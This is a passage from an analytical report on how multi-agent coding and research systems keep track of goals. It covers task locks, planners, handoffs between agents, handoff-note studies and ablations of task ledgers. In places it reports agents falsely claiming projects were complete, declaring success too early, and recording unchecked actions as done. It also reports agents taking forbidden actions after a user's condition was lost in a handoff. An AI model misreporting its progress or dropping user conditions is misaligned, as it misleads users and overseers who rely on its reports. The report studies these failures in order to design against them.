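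To claim a task, an agent created a small text file in a shared folder and named it after the task. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system Git forced the second to choose another. The agent then did the work, merged it with everyone else's and deleted the file. Carlini set no process for managing high-level goals, and agents usually took the most obvious next problem. He also instructed them to keep progress files up to date so that the next session could tell where the work stood.

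The difference in locking may help explain why this team got further. Cursor's agents had to queue for a single file, so one forgotten lock could hold up all of them. Carlini's agents each locked one task, so a forgotten lock would have blocked only that task. They also had hundreds of tests, and each agent could pick a different failing one.

That division stopped working when the agents began to compile Linux, which was effectively one giant task. Despite the lock files, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved the problem with a new test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result didn't work, the fault was in the randomly selected files, so each agent could look for bugs in different files.

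The tests also did much of the work of keeping the agents on the goal. An agent could close its own task, but a test could still show that the code was wrong. Carlini writes that a test has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents solve the wrong problem. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and he added stricter automatic tests to stop this. No agent could declare the whole project finished, because the harness always started another session. (One agent did end its own loop by accident, with a command that shut down the program running it.)

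The finished compiler can build Linux 6.9 and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, known for his work on the LLVM compiler, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But the agents could not produce start-up code small enough for Linux on x86 processors, so their compiler uses GCC for that part. Carlini calls this cheating, since the compiler was supposed to work without outside help.

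### Giving someone responsibility for the goal

Cursor instead introduced separate roles. A planner wrote out the approach and the deliverables, an executor was responsible for completing the plan, and workers did the individual tasks. A judge then decided whether the job was complete or needed another round. This resolved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for its slowest worker, and a plan written entirely in advance couldn't adapt to what the agents discovered.

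Lin then merged the planner into the executor, which no longer had to write its plan down. To limit drift, Cursor had agents rewrite their notes often instead of adding to them, and put reminders about the goal in their standing instructions. Cursor also removed the judge. The executor began to stop work at random, do workers' tasks itself and claim that the project was complete when it wasn't. Lin blames the executor's many jobs, which included planning, reviewing code and deciding when to stop. Removing the judge might also have contributed to the false claims of completion, but Cursor changed too much at once to tell.

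In the design that followed, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for and writes no code. When part of the project is large enough, the planner creates a subplanner to handle it, and that subplanner can create its own. Workers take tasks from the planners, work on their own copies of the code and have no information about the wider project. When a worker finishes, it reports what it did, where it departed from the task and any concerns. The harness passes the report to the planner that requested the work, which can then create more tasks.

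This puts the user's objective in one agent's context and keeps the details of the code out of that context. Lin thinks single agents drift on long jobs because they have to keep track of the overall goal, their current position and the immediate task all at once. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the benefit comes more from dividing the work than from any written record.

With this design, hundreds of agents worked on a browser for a week without anyone intervening. They followed their instructions closely, even when the instructions were poor. Told to implement web standards, some spent their time on obscure features. They also used existing software libraries for parts of the browser that Cursor wanted built from scratch, so the instructions for a later run listed the libraries they weren't allowed to use. Lin attributes both problems to the instructions. A planner responsible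 for the whole request can't enforce a condition that the request never states. According to Lin, Cursor still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift, and some agents ran for far too long.

### The shared task list in Claude Code

On 12 February 2026, Cursor announced in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* that customers on several of its paid plans could use long-running agents. Anthropic offers a smaller kind of team in Claude Code, its coding agent, as an experimental feature that users have to switch on. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends starting with three to five workers, called teammates, under one lead.

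The lead usually writes the task list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and can depend on other tasks. The lead can assign a task, or a teammate that has finished its work can claim the next free one. A file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task at the same time. Agents update the list with one tool that creates a task and another that changes its status. According to Anthropic, the older tool that these replace made the model send the whole list each time. A careless update with that tool could presumably drop an item.

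When a teammate marks a task as completed, Claude Code automatically unblocks any tasks that were waiting for it. Because the task list affects which work can start, mistakes in it are more serious than mistakes in an ordinary notes file. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes forget to mark a finished task, which leaves the dependent tasks blocked until someone corrects the status. Marking unfinished work as completed would let other teammates start building on it. Developers can guard against this with a hook, a small program that runs at a set moment. For example, a hook could run the project's tests whenever a teammate tries to close a task, and keep the task open if they fail.

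The lead may also decide that the team has finished while the task list still shows open tasks, or start doing the tasks itself instead of waiting. Anthropic advises users to tell it to carry on in the first case and to wait in the second. There is no mechanism like Magentic-One's stall counter to intervene automatically.

Teammates don't see the lead's conversation with the user. They receive the project's standing instructions and whatever the lead writes when it creates them, so the lead has to pass on any condition the user mentioned only in conversation. A teammate can write a plan before it changes any files, but Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. In Magentic-UI, the user has to accept the plan before work starts.

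Permissions are enforced more strictly than plans. A teammate can't approve a restricted action on the user's behalf, and a teammate that has been refused permission can't get around the refusal by asking another teammate to take the action. This offers some protection against overstepping even if the task list doesn't mention permissions.

### Recording decisions as well as tasks

Two agents' tasks can overlap even when a task list shows them as different. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports that two planners in Cursor's earlier system sometimes built the same thing in different parts of a project because neither knew about the other. Planners that did know about each other could repeatedly undo each other's changes to the same files.

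In Cursor's newer system, planners therefore record design decisions in shared documents, and any code that depends on a decision refers to the relevant document. An automatic check confirms that the reference is valid. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles their documents, and the references show which code has to change. The agents also maintain a short guide to anything unexpected they have encountered, which the harness gives to every new agent at the start.

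To test the changes, Cursor asked its old and new systems to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code or the internet, and didn't know about the tests Cursor would use to grade them. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, while the old one passed between 11% and 77%. With Grok 4.5, the old system ran into more than 70,000 conflicting changes within two hours, and Cursor paused it. The new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

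All these figures come from Cursor, which sells coding agents. The two systems had the same models and the same time, but Cursor had also changed its version control and how agents resolve conflicts and review code, so the results can't show how much the decision record helped. The harness doesn't suit every model. GPT-5.6 Sol went into runaway loops with the same prompts, and Cursor left it out of the comparison.

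Such long unsupervised runs are also unusual. The Decoder's article *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of agents in commercial use completed at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Completion scores also don't reflect how much code each system used in the SQLite experiment. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner and Cursor's Composer 2.5 as the workers, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old system used 64,305 lines of code and the new one used 9,908.

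## What carries the objective when agents hand a task to one another?

In Anthropic's research system and in Cursor's later designs, one agent keeps the user's request while others do the work. In a handoff, one agent transfers the whole task to another and stops working on it. No agent has to keep the request, so the objective carries over only if it is in the text that the next agent receives.

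### How control moves

OpenAI demonstrated the pattern in 2024 with Swarm, a small framework that its README, *Swarm (experimental, educational)*, describes as a teaching sample and not a production tool. Each Swarm agent had instructions, tools and functions for passing the conversation to another agent. In Analytics Vidhya's *How OpenAI Swarm Enhances Multi-Agent Collaboration?*, the example transfer function is a single line of code that returns the next agent. Swarm stored nothing between calls, so the agents' only memory was the conversation that the developer's program sent them.

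OpenAI replaced Swarm in 2025 with the Agents SDK, a toolkit for production use that kept the same idea. OpenAI's *Handoffs* uses the example of a customer-support app, where a handoff goes like this:

1. The triage agent, which talks to the customer first, has a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent` alongside its ordinary tools.
2. Its model decides that the case is about a refund and calls the tool.
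3. The harness makes the refund agent active, with its own instructions and tools, and gives it the conversation.
4. The refund agent now controls the task and can answer the customer directly or hand the task on.

The transfer itself doesn't include the objective. The source code on OpenAI's *Handoffs* reference page for the SDK shows that the tool's default reply contains only the new agent's name. Developers can have the model add a reason, a priority or a short summary, but the SDK passes these to the developer's own code for uses such as logging, so the refund agent still works from the conversation.

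An agent can also call another agent as a tool. The caller sends a subtask, waits for the result and carries on, much as the orchestrators in Magentic-One and Anthropic's system do. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this when a manager should write the final answer, and handoffs when a specialist should take over the conversation. Microsoft says that the receiving agent owns the whole task after a handoff, whereas an agent that calls another as a tool remains responsible for the task.

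### What the next agent sees

The two frameworks pass on different parts of the history:

| | OpenAI Agents SDK | Microsoft Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from the user and the agents | All of them, by default | All of them; each agent broadcasts its messages to the others |
| Tool calls and their results | Included by default | Not broadcast |
| What developers can change | They can filter the history, pack it into one message or write their own function to summarise it | They can restrict which agents hand off to which, and instruct agents what to put in their messages |
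| Separate record of the goal | None documented | None documented for handoffs |

The receiving agent doesn't get the earlier tool results, so Microsoft overstates when it writes that this agent has the full context of the work so far. For example, a returns agent might look up an order and find that the customer paid half of it with a gift card. The refund agent learns this only if the returns agent mentioned it in a message or the refund agent looks up the order again.

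OpenAI has changed its default for handoffs twice. According to its *Release process/changelog*, version 0.6.0 of the SDK packed the earlier conversation into a single message, and version 0.7.0 went back to passing the original messages unless developers choose otherwise. A later copy of the guide, *Handoffs*, describes packing as a beta feature that OpenAI is still stabilising. OpenAI calls the packed message a summary, but the default code appears to build it from the transcript without using a model to condense it. Packing also makes the customer's words part of an assistant message, which might affect how much weight the next model gives them.

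Neither framework gives handoffs anything like a task ledger. The progress ledger and stall checks in Microsoft's framework belong to the Magentic pattern, so two agents in a handoff workflow could pass a customer back and forth without triggering a new plan. Developers have to add their own limits. Microsoft's training unit *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* suggests calling in a person after two failed attempts to hand a task to different agents.

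### Fewer calls and less paraphrasing

The main practical argument for handoffs is that they use fewer model calls. Suppose a customer exchanges ten messages with a refund specialist and no agent needs any other tools. With handoffs, the triage agent makes one call and the specialist makes ten, for a total of 11. If a supervisor must pass every message to the specialist and then write every reply to the customer, each exchange takes three calls, for a total of 30.

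A direct handoff also avoids relaying information through a central agent. In the online shop described in Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026), the returns agent can pass a customer straight to the orders agent, because going back through triage "would cost a turn and risk losing context".

Fu-Hinthorn (2025) compared three designs in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, a study for LangChain, which makes software for building agents. The designs were a single agent with every tool, a "swarm" of agents that hand off to one another, and a supervisor that delegates to specialists and writes every reply. Each design ran GPT-4o on 100 retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Fu-Hinthorn then added up to six irrelevant domains, such as a pharmacy and a restaurant, each with 19 tools and its own instructions.

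The single agent did slightly better than the swarm and the supervisor with one irrelevant domain, but its score fell sharply with two or more. The swarm slightly outperformed the supervisor throughout. The supervisor always used more tokens than the swarm. Token use stayed roughly level for both as domains were added, but kept growing for the single agent. Fu-Hinthorn plots the success rates and token counts without stating the values, so the exact size of the swarm's lead is unknown.

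Fu-Hinthorn attributes most of the supervisor's errors to paraphrasing, and compares it to the game of telephone. The supervisor's score rose by nearly 50% from its first version after LangChain let it forward a specialist's reply word for word, removed its routing messages from the specialists' context and tried different names for the delegation tool. Much of the original gap therefore came from how LangChain had built the supervisor rather than from using one.

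The benchmark also favours handoffs because every task needed only one specialist, and a single transfer at the start was enough. It can't show whether a customer's condition would reach the last agent in a chain of three or four.

### A refund with a condition

Suppose a customer writes, "Order 1234 arrived broken. Refund only to the original card, because I've lost access to my store account." The triage agent hands the case to a returns agent, which checks photos of the damage and passes the case to a refund agent. The refund agent has instructions to offer store credit where possible because it is faster.

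| What the refund agent receives | What it is likely to do |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | It reads the condition in the customer's own words and refunds the card. |
| "Photos confirm damage to order 1234. Customer wants a refund." | It issues store credit, since nothing suggests that the customer set a condition. |
| "Photos confirm damage to order 1234. Customer would prefer the original card." | It treats the card as a preference and issues store credit because it is faster. |

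*Facts Without Rules* (2026), which concerns private information, describes the loss in the second row: an agent that receives a fact without its restriction can't tell that one ever applied. The loss in the third row may be harder to catch, because a search of the note for "card" would still find the word.

A supervisor could make the same mistake when it briefs the refund agent. But it would still have the customer's message when the result came back, so it might notice the error before replying. That would help only if the shop could still reverse the credit.

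### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured this kind of weakening across 1,296 runs with six model configurations. The tasks were invented office requests, such as sending a document to a vendor before the security team had approved it. One model call reviewed the full case and correctly identified the missing approval as a reason to stop. A second call wrote a handoff note, and a third chose an action from that note without seeing the full policy.

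When the note carried the reviewer's finding unchanged, the agent in the third call never chose a forbidden action. When the note left the next agent to sort out the approval, 76.7% of notes no longer worked as a reason to stop, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of runs. Simulated compression over several stages damaged more notes (97.2%) but led to forbidden actions in fewer runs (31.9%).

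These figures don't measure how often ordinary agents weaken a condition, because Sun and colleagues deliberately steered the notes towards each kind of damage and had the final agent treat anything short of an explicit stop as no obstacle. The results also varied by model. With extended reasoning off, 70.4% of notes across all conditions lost their force with DS-V4-Pro, compared with 2.9% in a smaller follow-up sample with GPT-5.4.

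The repair experiment is more useful for designing a handoff note. Sun and colleagues took 64 notes, most of them damaged, and ran each through two executors. The executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. This fell to zero when the notes included four pieces of information: that the action must not go ahead, what is missing, who can provide it, and what to do in the meantime. For the refund, the note would read: "Do not refund to anything except the original card. Any other method needs the customer's consent, which only the customer can give. If the card fails, ask."

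The explicit prohibition seems to matter most. In a related test with newly written notes, adding only the instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing requirement left them at 73.4%. A note that only records that the customer hasn't agreed to store credit may therefore not stop the next agent from issuing it.

Prompting the final agent to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, from 85.2% to 1.6%. But the notes did not change, so any later agent that relied on them without the same prompt could still take a forbidden action. A test that scored only the final action would not detect this remaining risk.

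### Summaries of summaries

Microsoft calls the gradual loss of information through repeated summaries "context collapse" and advises developers never to summarise raw data more than once. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides strong evidence for that rule.

Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules and gave six models eight attempts at each. In one arrangement, a single agent made all eight attempts and remembered everything. In another, eight agents made one attempt each, and each passed a note of at most 300 characters to the next. Two further arrangements changed what the note's writer could read or replaced the note with the full record. These are the average scores for GPT-6.1 Sol over the last four attempts, on the ten games where passing notes cost it the most:

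| What the next agent received | What the writer of the note could read | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every attempt | 3.47 |
| The record of every attempt | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory, since the agent never changed | No note | 4.24 |

The chain of notes lowered the score from 4.24 to 1.65, a loss of 2.59 points. Writing each note from the previous one accounts for 1.82 of those points (3.47 − 1.65), or 70%. Compressing the record once accounts for another 0.82, and changing agents caused no loss. Over all 56 games, the gap was smaller, at 0.64 points (4.41 against 3.77).

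Liu told the writers to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but this format didn't help, and the score was 1.57. Magentic-One's orchestrator has an advantage over those writers because it can read the current conversation, but after a stall it too has to build on its own earlier notes.

The games are artificial, and their rules took several attempts to work out, whereas the customer stated the refund condition in one sentence. In Liu's chains with GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time. At that rate, if each rewrite were independent, a condition would still be right after four rewrites only 63% of the time (0.89⁴).

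Passing on everything exposes the next agent to context rot. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a way to separate that effect from the loss of information. It measures loss as the negative logarithm of the probability of success, and defines the handoff tax as

*h* = (loss from the summary − loss from the full record) + (expected loss from the longer context − expected loss from the shorter one).

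Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time with the full record and 70% with a summary. The losses are 0.22 and 0.36, a difference of about 0.13. If the longer context by itself adds 0.10 to the loss, the handoff tax is 0.23. The missing information reduced performance more than the success rates suggest, because the shorter context offset part of the reduction.

Passing on the full record can also save tokens. *Handoff Debt* (2026) examines coding agents that take over interrupted work. A successor that received the raw log of commands and results started with a large prompt, but often needed fewer exploratory steps and used fewer tokens overall. One that received only the code had to repeat tests and work out what its predecessor had intended. Free-form summaries were competitive in several conditions. For longer chains, Microsoft recommends stopping after three or four handoffs and returning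 the remaining work to an orchestrator for a new plan.

### Who is responsible for the whole request?

Liu's result suggests that the objective survives a change of agent if the full record is passed on. But all of Liu's agents had the same job. In a handoff workflow, each specialist has narrower instructions, such as Microsoft's example "You process refund requests". If the customer also wanted a replacement for a second item, the refund agent could read that request and still deal only with the refund. A full history can also pass on an earlier agent's drift from the objective.

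The harness doesn't check for unfinished parts of the request. By default, the workflow returns control to the user when the active agent finishes a turn without a handoff. Developers can set their own stopping condition, but the one in Microsoft's sample code only checks whether the latest message contains the word "welcome". According to *Handoffs*, OpenAI's automatic input checks apply only to the first agent in the chain, and its output checks apply only to the agent that gives the final answer. To add checks in between, developers have to attach them to individual tools.

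This argument against handoffs rests mostly on how handoffs are designed. LangChain's benchmark didn't test it. The trouble with Cursor's early team of equal agents may support it, but those agents didn't hand control to one another.

A developer can protect the refund condition without adding an orchestrator by having the refund tool enforce it. Microsoft lets developers require a person's approval before the tool runs. But in its sample code, the refund tool takes only an order number, so the approval request doesn't show where the money will go. The developer would have to add the payment method to the tool's inputs, or store the customer's condition in the application and have the tool reject any other method.

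## Do agents do worse when the ledger is taken away?

Agents in a handoff workflow manage without a task ledger, so a ledger isn't essential, but it may still help agents complete more tasks. An ablation can test this directly. Microsoft's researchers ran something close to an ablation with Magentic-One in 2024, and three studies from 2026 add evidence. Most of the results favour a structured record, but the benefit tends to look smaller when the comparison changes little else.

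### The 31% drop in Magentic-One

Fourney and colleagues replaced Magentic-One's orchestrator with AutoGen's group chat mechanism, which only decides which agent speaks next. They ran both versions on GAIA's 165 validation questions, using GPT-4o, and performance fell by 31% with the replacement. In separate runs, they kept the full orchestrator and removed workers instead. Performance then fell by between 21%, without the agents that write and run code, and 39%, without FileSurfer.

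Fourney and colleagues don't say whether these percentages are relative, but they almost certainly are. The GPT-4o version scored 32.33% on GAIA's test questions. If it did about as well on the validation questions, a loss of 39 percentage points would put its score below zero. A relative drop of 31% would lower it from about 32% to about 22%, or from roughly 53 correct answers to 37.

A gap of 16 questions is not large for a test of this size. If the two runs count as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

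1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores and *n* is the number of questions. With 53 and 37 correct answers out of 165, the difference is 9.7 points and the margin is 9.6. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about 19 points.

This margin of error is probably too wide, because both versions answered the same questions and can be compared question by question. If, for example, the simple orchestrator missed 24 questions that the full one solved, and solved 8 that the full one missed, the margin would narrow to about 6.6 points. Even so, the data can't rank the parts of the system. Removing Coder, the ledgers or FileSurfer led to losses of 21%, 31% and 39% respectively, or about 11, 16 and 21 questions. These losses are too close together to show that the ledgers matter more than Coder or less than FileSurfer.

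### What else the simple orchestrator lacked

The larger problem is that the simple orchestrator lacked planning, progress tracking, loop detection and explicit instructions for the workers, as well as the ledgers. Any of these gaps could account for part of the drop.

The missing instructions may have mattered a great deal, because without them WebSurfer had to work out from the conversation what to click next. An orchestrator without ledgers that still gave instructions might have done much better.

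The full orchestrator also fills in a progress ledger before each instruction, while the simple one only picks a speaker. Some of the benefit might come from the extra reasoning this requires rather than from keeping a record.

An ablation can also understate what a part contributes, because the remaining agents may compensate for its absence. When Fourney and colleagues removed Coder and ComputerTerminal, FileSurfer read the code for one task and predicted its output. When they removed FileSurfer, the other agents looked for an online PDF viewer. Similarly, a simple orchestrator without a ledger could presumably follow some of the agents' progress by reading the conversation.

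Fourney and colleagues suspect that their design adds a fixed overhead, which helps on long tasks but creates more chances for error on short ones. Their AssistantBench results fit this. The GPT-4o version scored 69.9% on easy tasks, against 81% for the best comparable system, but led on hard tasks, 16.9% to 13.3%. The GAIA results show the opposite pattern. The version with o1-preview narrowly beat the best listed system on the easiest level (54.84% to 53.76%) but trailed it on the two harder ones. These comparisons involve different systems and models, so they are weak evidence for or against ledgers.

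### A ledger, a summary and a raw history

*Omni-Decision* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of difficulty more directly. Its agent answers questions that combine video, audio, images, web pages and calculation. One question is how many days separate the Fiji and Los Angeles scenes in a travel video, how many full weeks that makes, and whether a leap day affects the answer.

Before it uses any tools, the agent turns the question into a ledger with four parts: needs that are still open, slots for facts and calculations, confirmed evidence with its source, and unresolved conflicts. For the travel video, it opened five needs, starting with the two dates. It then found title cards reading "Oct 26th" and "January 15th", recorded where each appeared, and calculated a gap of 81 days. After each tool call, a critic judges whether the result meets a need, and an ordinary program updates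 the ledger. The agent is ready to answer when

ready = (no essential need is open) and (every slot is filled) and (no conflict remains).

The ablation covered all 360 questions in a benchmark called OmniGAIA. GPT-5.2 did the planning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro examined the media. Three versions of the agent had the same tools and a limit of 15 steps, but the planner read a different record in each:

| What the planner read | Easy (122 questions) | Medium (160) | Hard (78) | All (360) |
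|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ledger | 91.0% | 78.8% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| A rolling summary | 77.0% | 63.1% | 65.4% | 68.3% |
| The raw history | 74.6% | 55.0% | 48.7% | 60.3% |

The agent scored about 16 points higher with the ledger than with the raw history on easy questions, and 23 to 24 points higher on medium and hard ones. Ma and colleagues attribute the larger gain on harder questions to task length, since a longer task makes it harder to keep track of which needs are still open. But the raw-history version also lost the readiness check and the check on the final answer, so the planner alone decided when to stop. Some of the overall 21-point gain must come from those checks.

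The summary is a better control. After each tool call, an extra model call updated a summary of confirmed facts, unfinished goals and whether the agent could attempt an answer. Ma and colleagues kept the summary no longer than the ledger at the same step, and left the critic and the stopping rules in place. Agents with the ledger still did 13.1 points better, with a margin of error of about 6.3 points by the same formula. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the four studies that a ledger raises task completion.

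The comparison with the summary supports a narrower claim than the comparison with the raw history. A summary that lists confirmed facts and unfinished goals is a kind of ledger written as prose, so the 13 points measure how much the ledger's fixed structure helps an agent that already has a record.

The pattern by difficulty also disappears in this comparison. The ledger led the summary by 14 points on easy questions, 16 on medium ones and 6 on hard ones. The lead on hard questions is only five correct answers (56 against 51) and could be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 14 points. On hard questions, a summary seems to recover most of the accuracy lost with the raw history.

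A ledger doesn't make up for a weak planner. When Ma and colleagues kept the ledger but replaced GPT-5.2 with Qwen3.5-Plus, the score fell to 58.1%, slightly below GPT-5.2 with no ledger at all. With the much weaker Qwen3-Omni-30B, it fell to 14.7%. The weak planners mostly gave up or answered while the ledger still listed open needs.

The measured benefit of a ledger also depends on the baseline. Ma and colleagues ran a minimal agent with the same two models and access to tools, but no structure for organising results. It scored 5.6%, while the raw-history version, which also had no ledger, scored 60.3%. Anyone who used only the minimal agent as a baseline would credit the ledger with a gain of 76 points.

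The comparison lacks a simple control in which placeholders replace old tool results. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which this worked as well as having a model summarise the results. If much of the ledger's benefit comes from clearing away long web pages and video descriptions, placeholders might provide some of it without a ledger.

The system also has no separate workers. One planner chooses every tool call, and the same model serves as the critic and writes the final answer. The results therefore show that a structured record can help a planner, but not how much it helps an orchestrator that directs other agents.

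### Milestones in a team with workers

*E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that does have an orchestrator and separate workers. The system's record lists completed milestones and their results. A milestone is an intermediate goal that someone could check independently, such as confirming that a purchased item matches its specification.

The orchestrator proposes one milestone at a time. It divides the milestone into subtasks, notes their dependencies, and assigns each subtask to a worker. Subtasks that don't depend on each other run in parallel. The system then adds a summary of the workers' output to the list, and the orchestrator uses the updated list to choose the next milestone or finish. Unlike Magentic-One's progress ledger, the list has no entry for whether the team is stuck.

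Liu and colleagues trained the orchestrator, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards decisions that lead to good results. Their method returns to a decision partway through a run, tries several alternatives from that point and compares the outcomes. In the main ablations, they kept the milestones and changed the training. One version learned from complete, independent runs instead.

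MAS-Orchestra, one of the systems they compared against, offers a useful contrast because its orchestrator plans the whole workflow in a single decision. It had the same orchestrator model, workers, tools and training settings. The table gives average scores with Qwen2.5-7B workers, and the MAS-Orchestra averages come from its scores on the individual benchmarks:

| System | Mathematics | Household and shopping tasks | Research questions |
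|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones, with branching training | 52.3 | 66.5 | 14.2 |
| Milestones, with ordinary training | 48.8 | 62.3 | 10.0 |
| Whole plan at once (MAS-Orchestra) | 49.1 | 63.9 | 10.4 |

The full system beat MAS-Orchestra by about 3 to 4 points in each of the three areas, but with ordinary training the milestone system did slightly worse in all three. Working one milestone at a time may therefore help little until the orchestrator has learned to choose good milestones.

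The milestones may still be useful. They provide the decision points at which the branching method compares alternatives, so each may work well only with the other. MAS-Orchestra also differs from the milestone system in more than its planning, so comparing the two systems can't isolate the effect of one part as an ablation can.

The workers also wrote more when the orchestrator had ordinary training. Their weighted output rose from 6,200 to 7,800 tokens per mathematics problem, from 3,300 to 4,400 per household or shopping task, and from 10,400 to 11,800 per research question. Liu and colleagues count only the workers' output, so these figures exclude the tokens the orchestrator uses to write milestones and plans.

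### Removing only the state record

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most precise test of removing a ledger. Its system, E-Ledger, carries out tasks in ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage equipment, staff accounts and support requests. An action in ServiceNow can have effects that the software doesn't report. For example, assigning a laptop to someone might change the laptop's priority, and company policy might then forbid transferring it.

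E-Ledger's record has two parts. One holds the current state of the task, including the relevant users, equipment and progress, and a state-tracking agent updates it after each action. The other holds hidden rules the system learned during training, such as the effect on priority. A separate program checks every proposed action against company policy. Only one agent chooses actions, so this system also lacks workers like Magentic-One's.

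Gao and colleagues removed each part in turn, using GLM-5.3-Flash on 20 test tasks from a benchmark called World of Workflows. Completed tasks include correct refusals of tasks that policy made impossible:

| Version | Tasks completed | Completed without breaking policy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 16 | 15 |
| Without the record of current state | 15 | 13 |
| Without the learned rules | 11 | 8 |
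| Without the policy check | 16 | 14 |

Removing the record of current state, the part most like a progress ledger, reduced completed tasks by one and safe completions by two. Gao and colleagues explain that an agent on a long workflow can lose track of a record's current state and act on an outdated one. That is plausible, but with 20 tasks, differences of one or two could easily be due to chance.

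The learned rules mattered far more. They describe how the software behaves and apply to many tasks, but they don't track progress. If Gao and colleagues had removed the whole ledger at once, they would have measured a large effect and might have credited it to state tracking.

The agent's prompt also includes a short history of executed actions, rejected actions and task progress, separate from the record of current state. If the ablation left that history in place, it removed only one of two overlapping records.

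### When a record brought little or no gain

Gao and colleagues also tested E-Ledger before it had learned any hidden rules. At that stage the system consisted mainly of the state record and the policy check. They compared it with ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, on the same 20 test tasks with four models:

| Model | Completed: ReAct | Completed: E-Ledger | Safely completed: ReAct | Safely completed: E-Ledger |
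|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 11 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kimi-K3 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 11 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 11 | 5 | 10 |
| Total of 80 | 40 | 34 | 23 | 28 |

E-Ledger completed fewer tasks than ReAct with three of the four models, and cost 1.7 to 2.3 times as much per task. It completed more tasks safely overall, but that gain came entirely from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The policy check makes this result hard to interpret, because a program that blocks actions can lower completion even if the state record helps. The result does show that adding a record and a check to an agent doesn't reliably make it finish more work.

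Other comparisons also found no clear gain. Ma and colleagues' ledger did not reliably outperform a summary on hard questions, and the milestone system did no better than a complete initial plan when both had ordinary training. In Liu's text games, writing handoff notes in a ledger format didn't help either.

The kind of material an agent reads may explain part of the difference. Ma and colleagues' agent had to pick out a few facts from full web pages and long descriptions of videos, and with a ledger, the planner didn't have to reread all of that. An agent whose tools return short, relevant results has less to gain from a ledger.

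Published results may also overstate the benefit. All four research teams tested their own systems, and a team whose ledger made no difference would have less reason to publish.

### What a clean ablation would need

A controlled test of Magentic-One would compare four versions of the orchestrator: with both ledgers, with only the task ledger, with only the progress ledger, and with neither. Every version would keep the user's request in the prompt, choose the next worker and give that worker an explicit instruction. The model, workers, tools and limits on steps and tokens would stay the same.

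The versions without a progress ledger would need another way to trigger a new plan, such as replanning after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise the test would remove replanning along with the record. A fifth version could replace both ledgers with a summary of the same length, as Ma and colleagues did, to separate the benefit of the ledgers' structure from the benefit of having any record.

The test would also need enough tasks. For two versions that each succeed about half the time, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* requires roughly

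*n* = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

tasks per version. That is about 390 tasks for a difference of 10 points and 1,570 for 5 points. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number. If the two versions disagree on a fifth of the tasks, about 155 would be enough to detect a 10-point difference and 625 to detect a 5-point one. GAIA's 165 validation questions could therefore reveal a large effect but would probably miss a small one.

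The existing comparisons each meet some of these conditions:

| Comparison | What changed besides the record | Separate workers? | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourney and colleagues: full or simple orchestrator | Planning, loop detection, replanning and instructions to workers | Yes | 165 questions |
| Ma and colleagues: ledger or raw history | Screening of tool results, readiness check and answer check | No | 360 questions |
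| Ma and colleagues: ledger or summary | An extra model call to write the summary | No | 360 questions |
| Liu and colleagues: milestones or whole plan at once | Other differences between the two systems, including training | Yes | Seven benchmarks |
| Gao and colleagues: with or without the state record | Little, since they removed a single component | No | 20 tasks |

Ma and colleagues' comparison with a summary comes closest to an answer, because it has a fair control and enough test questions to detect the effect it found. It would have to be repeated with an orchestrator and separate workers to settle the matter for systems like Magentic-One. Microsoft's Agent Framework would suit this test, since developers can replace the manager's prompts while keeping the same workers.

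## Does it help to check entries before they enter the record?

The comparisons so far tested whether agents do better with a record, not whether its entries were true. In most of the systems described, an entry is based on a report from the agent that did the work. If a worker reports that it updated a spreadsheet but the save failed, the orchestrator marks the item as done and plans the next step as if the save had worked. A single-loop agent might still find the failed save in its context, but an orchestrator that has only the worker's summary cannot. Magentic-One tends to declare success too early, which is one form of this problem.

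*Gamma* (2026) describes a robotics system in which one agent keeps a written memory of what the robot has done. Without a check, that agent sometimes records an action as finished based on how long it usually takes rather than on what the camera shows. *Gamma* therefore treats each entry as a claim, which a verifier compares with the camera frames and then admits, corrects, rejects or defers. A deferred claim has no effect, so the robot keeps working on its previous subgoal until the evidence arrives.

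### One audited round at a time

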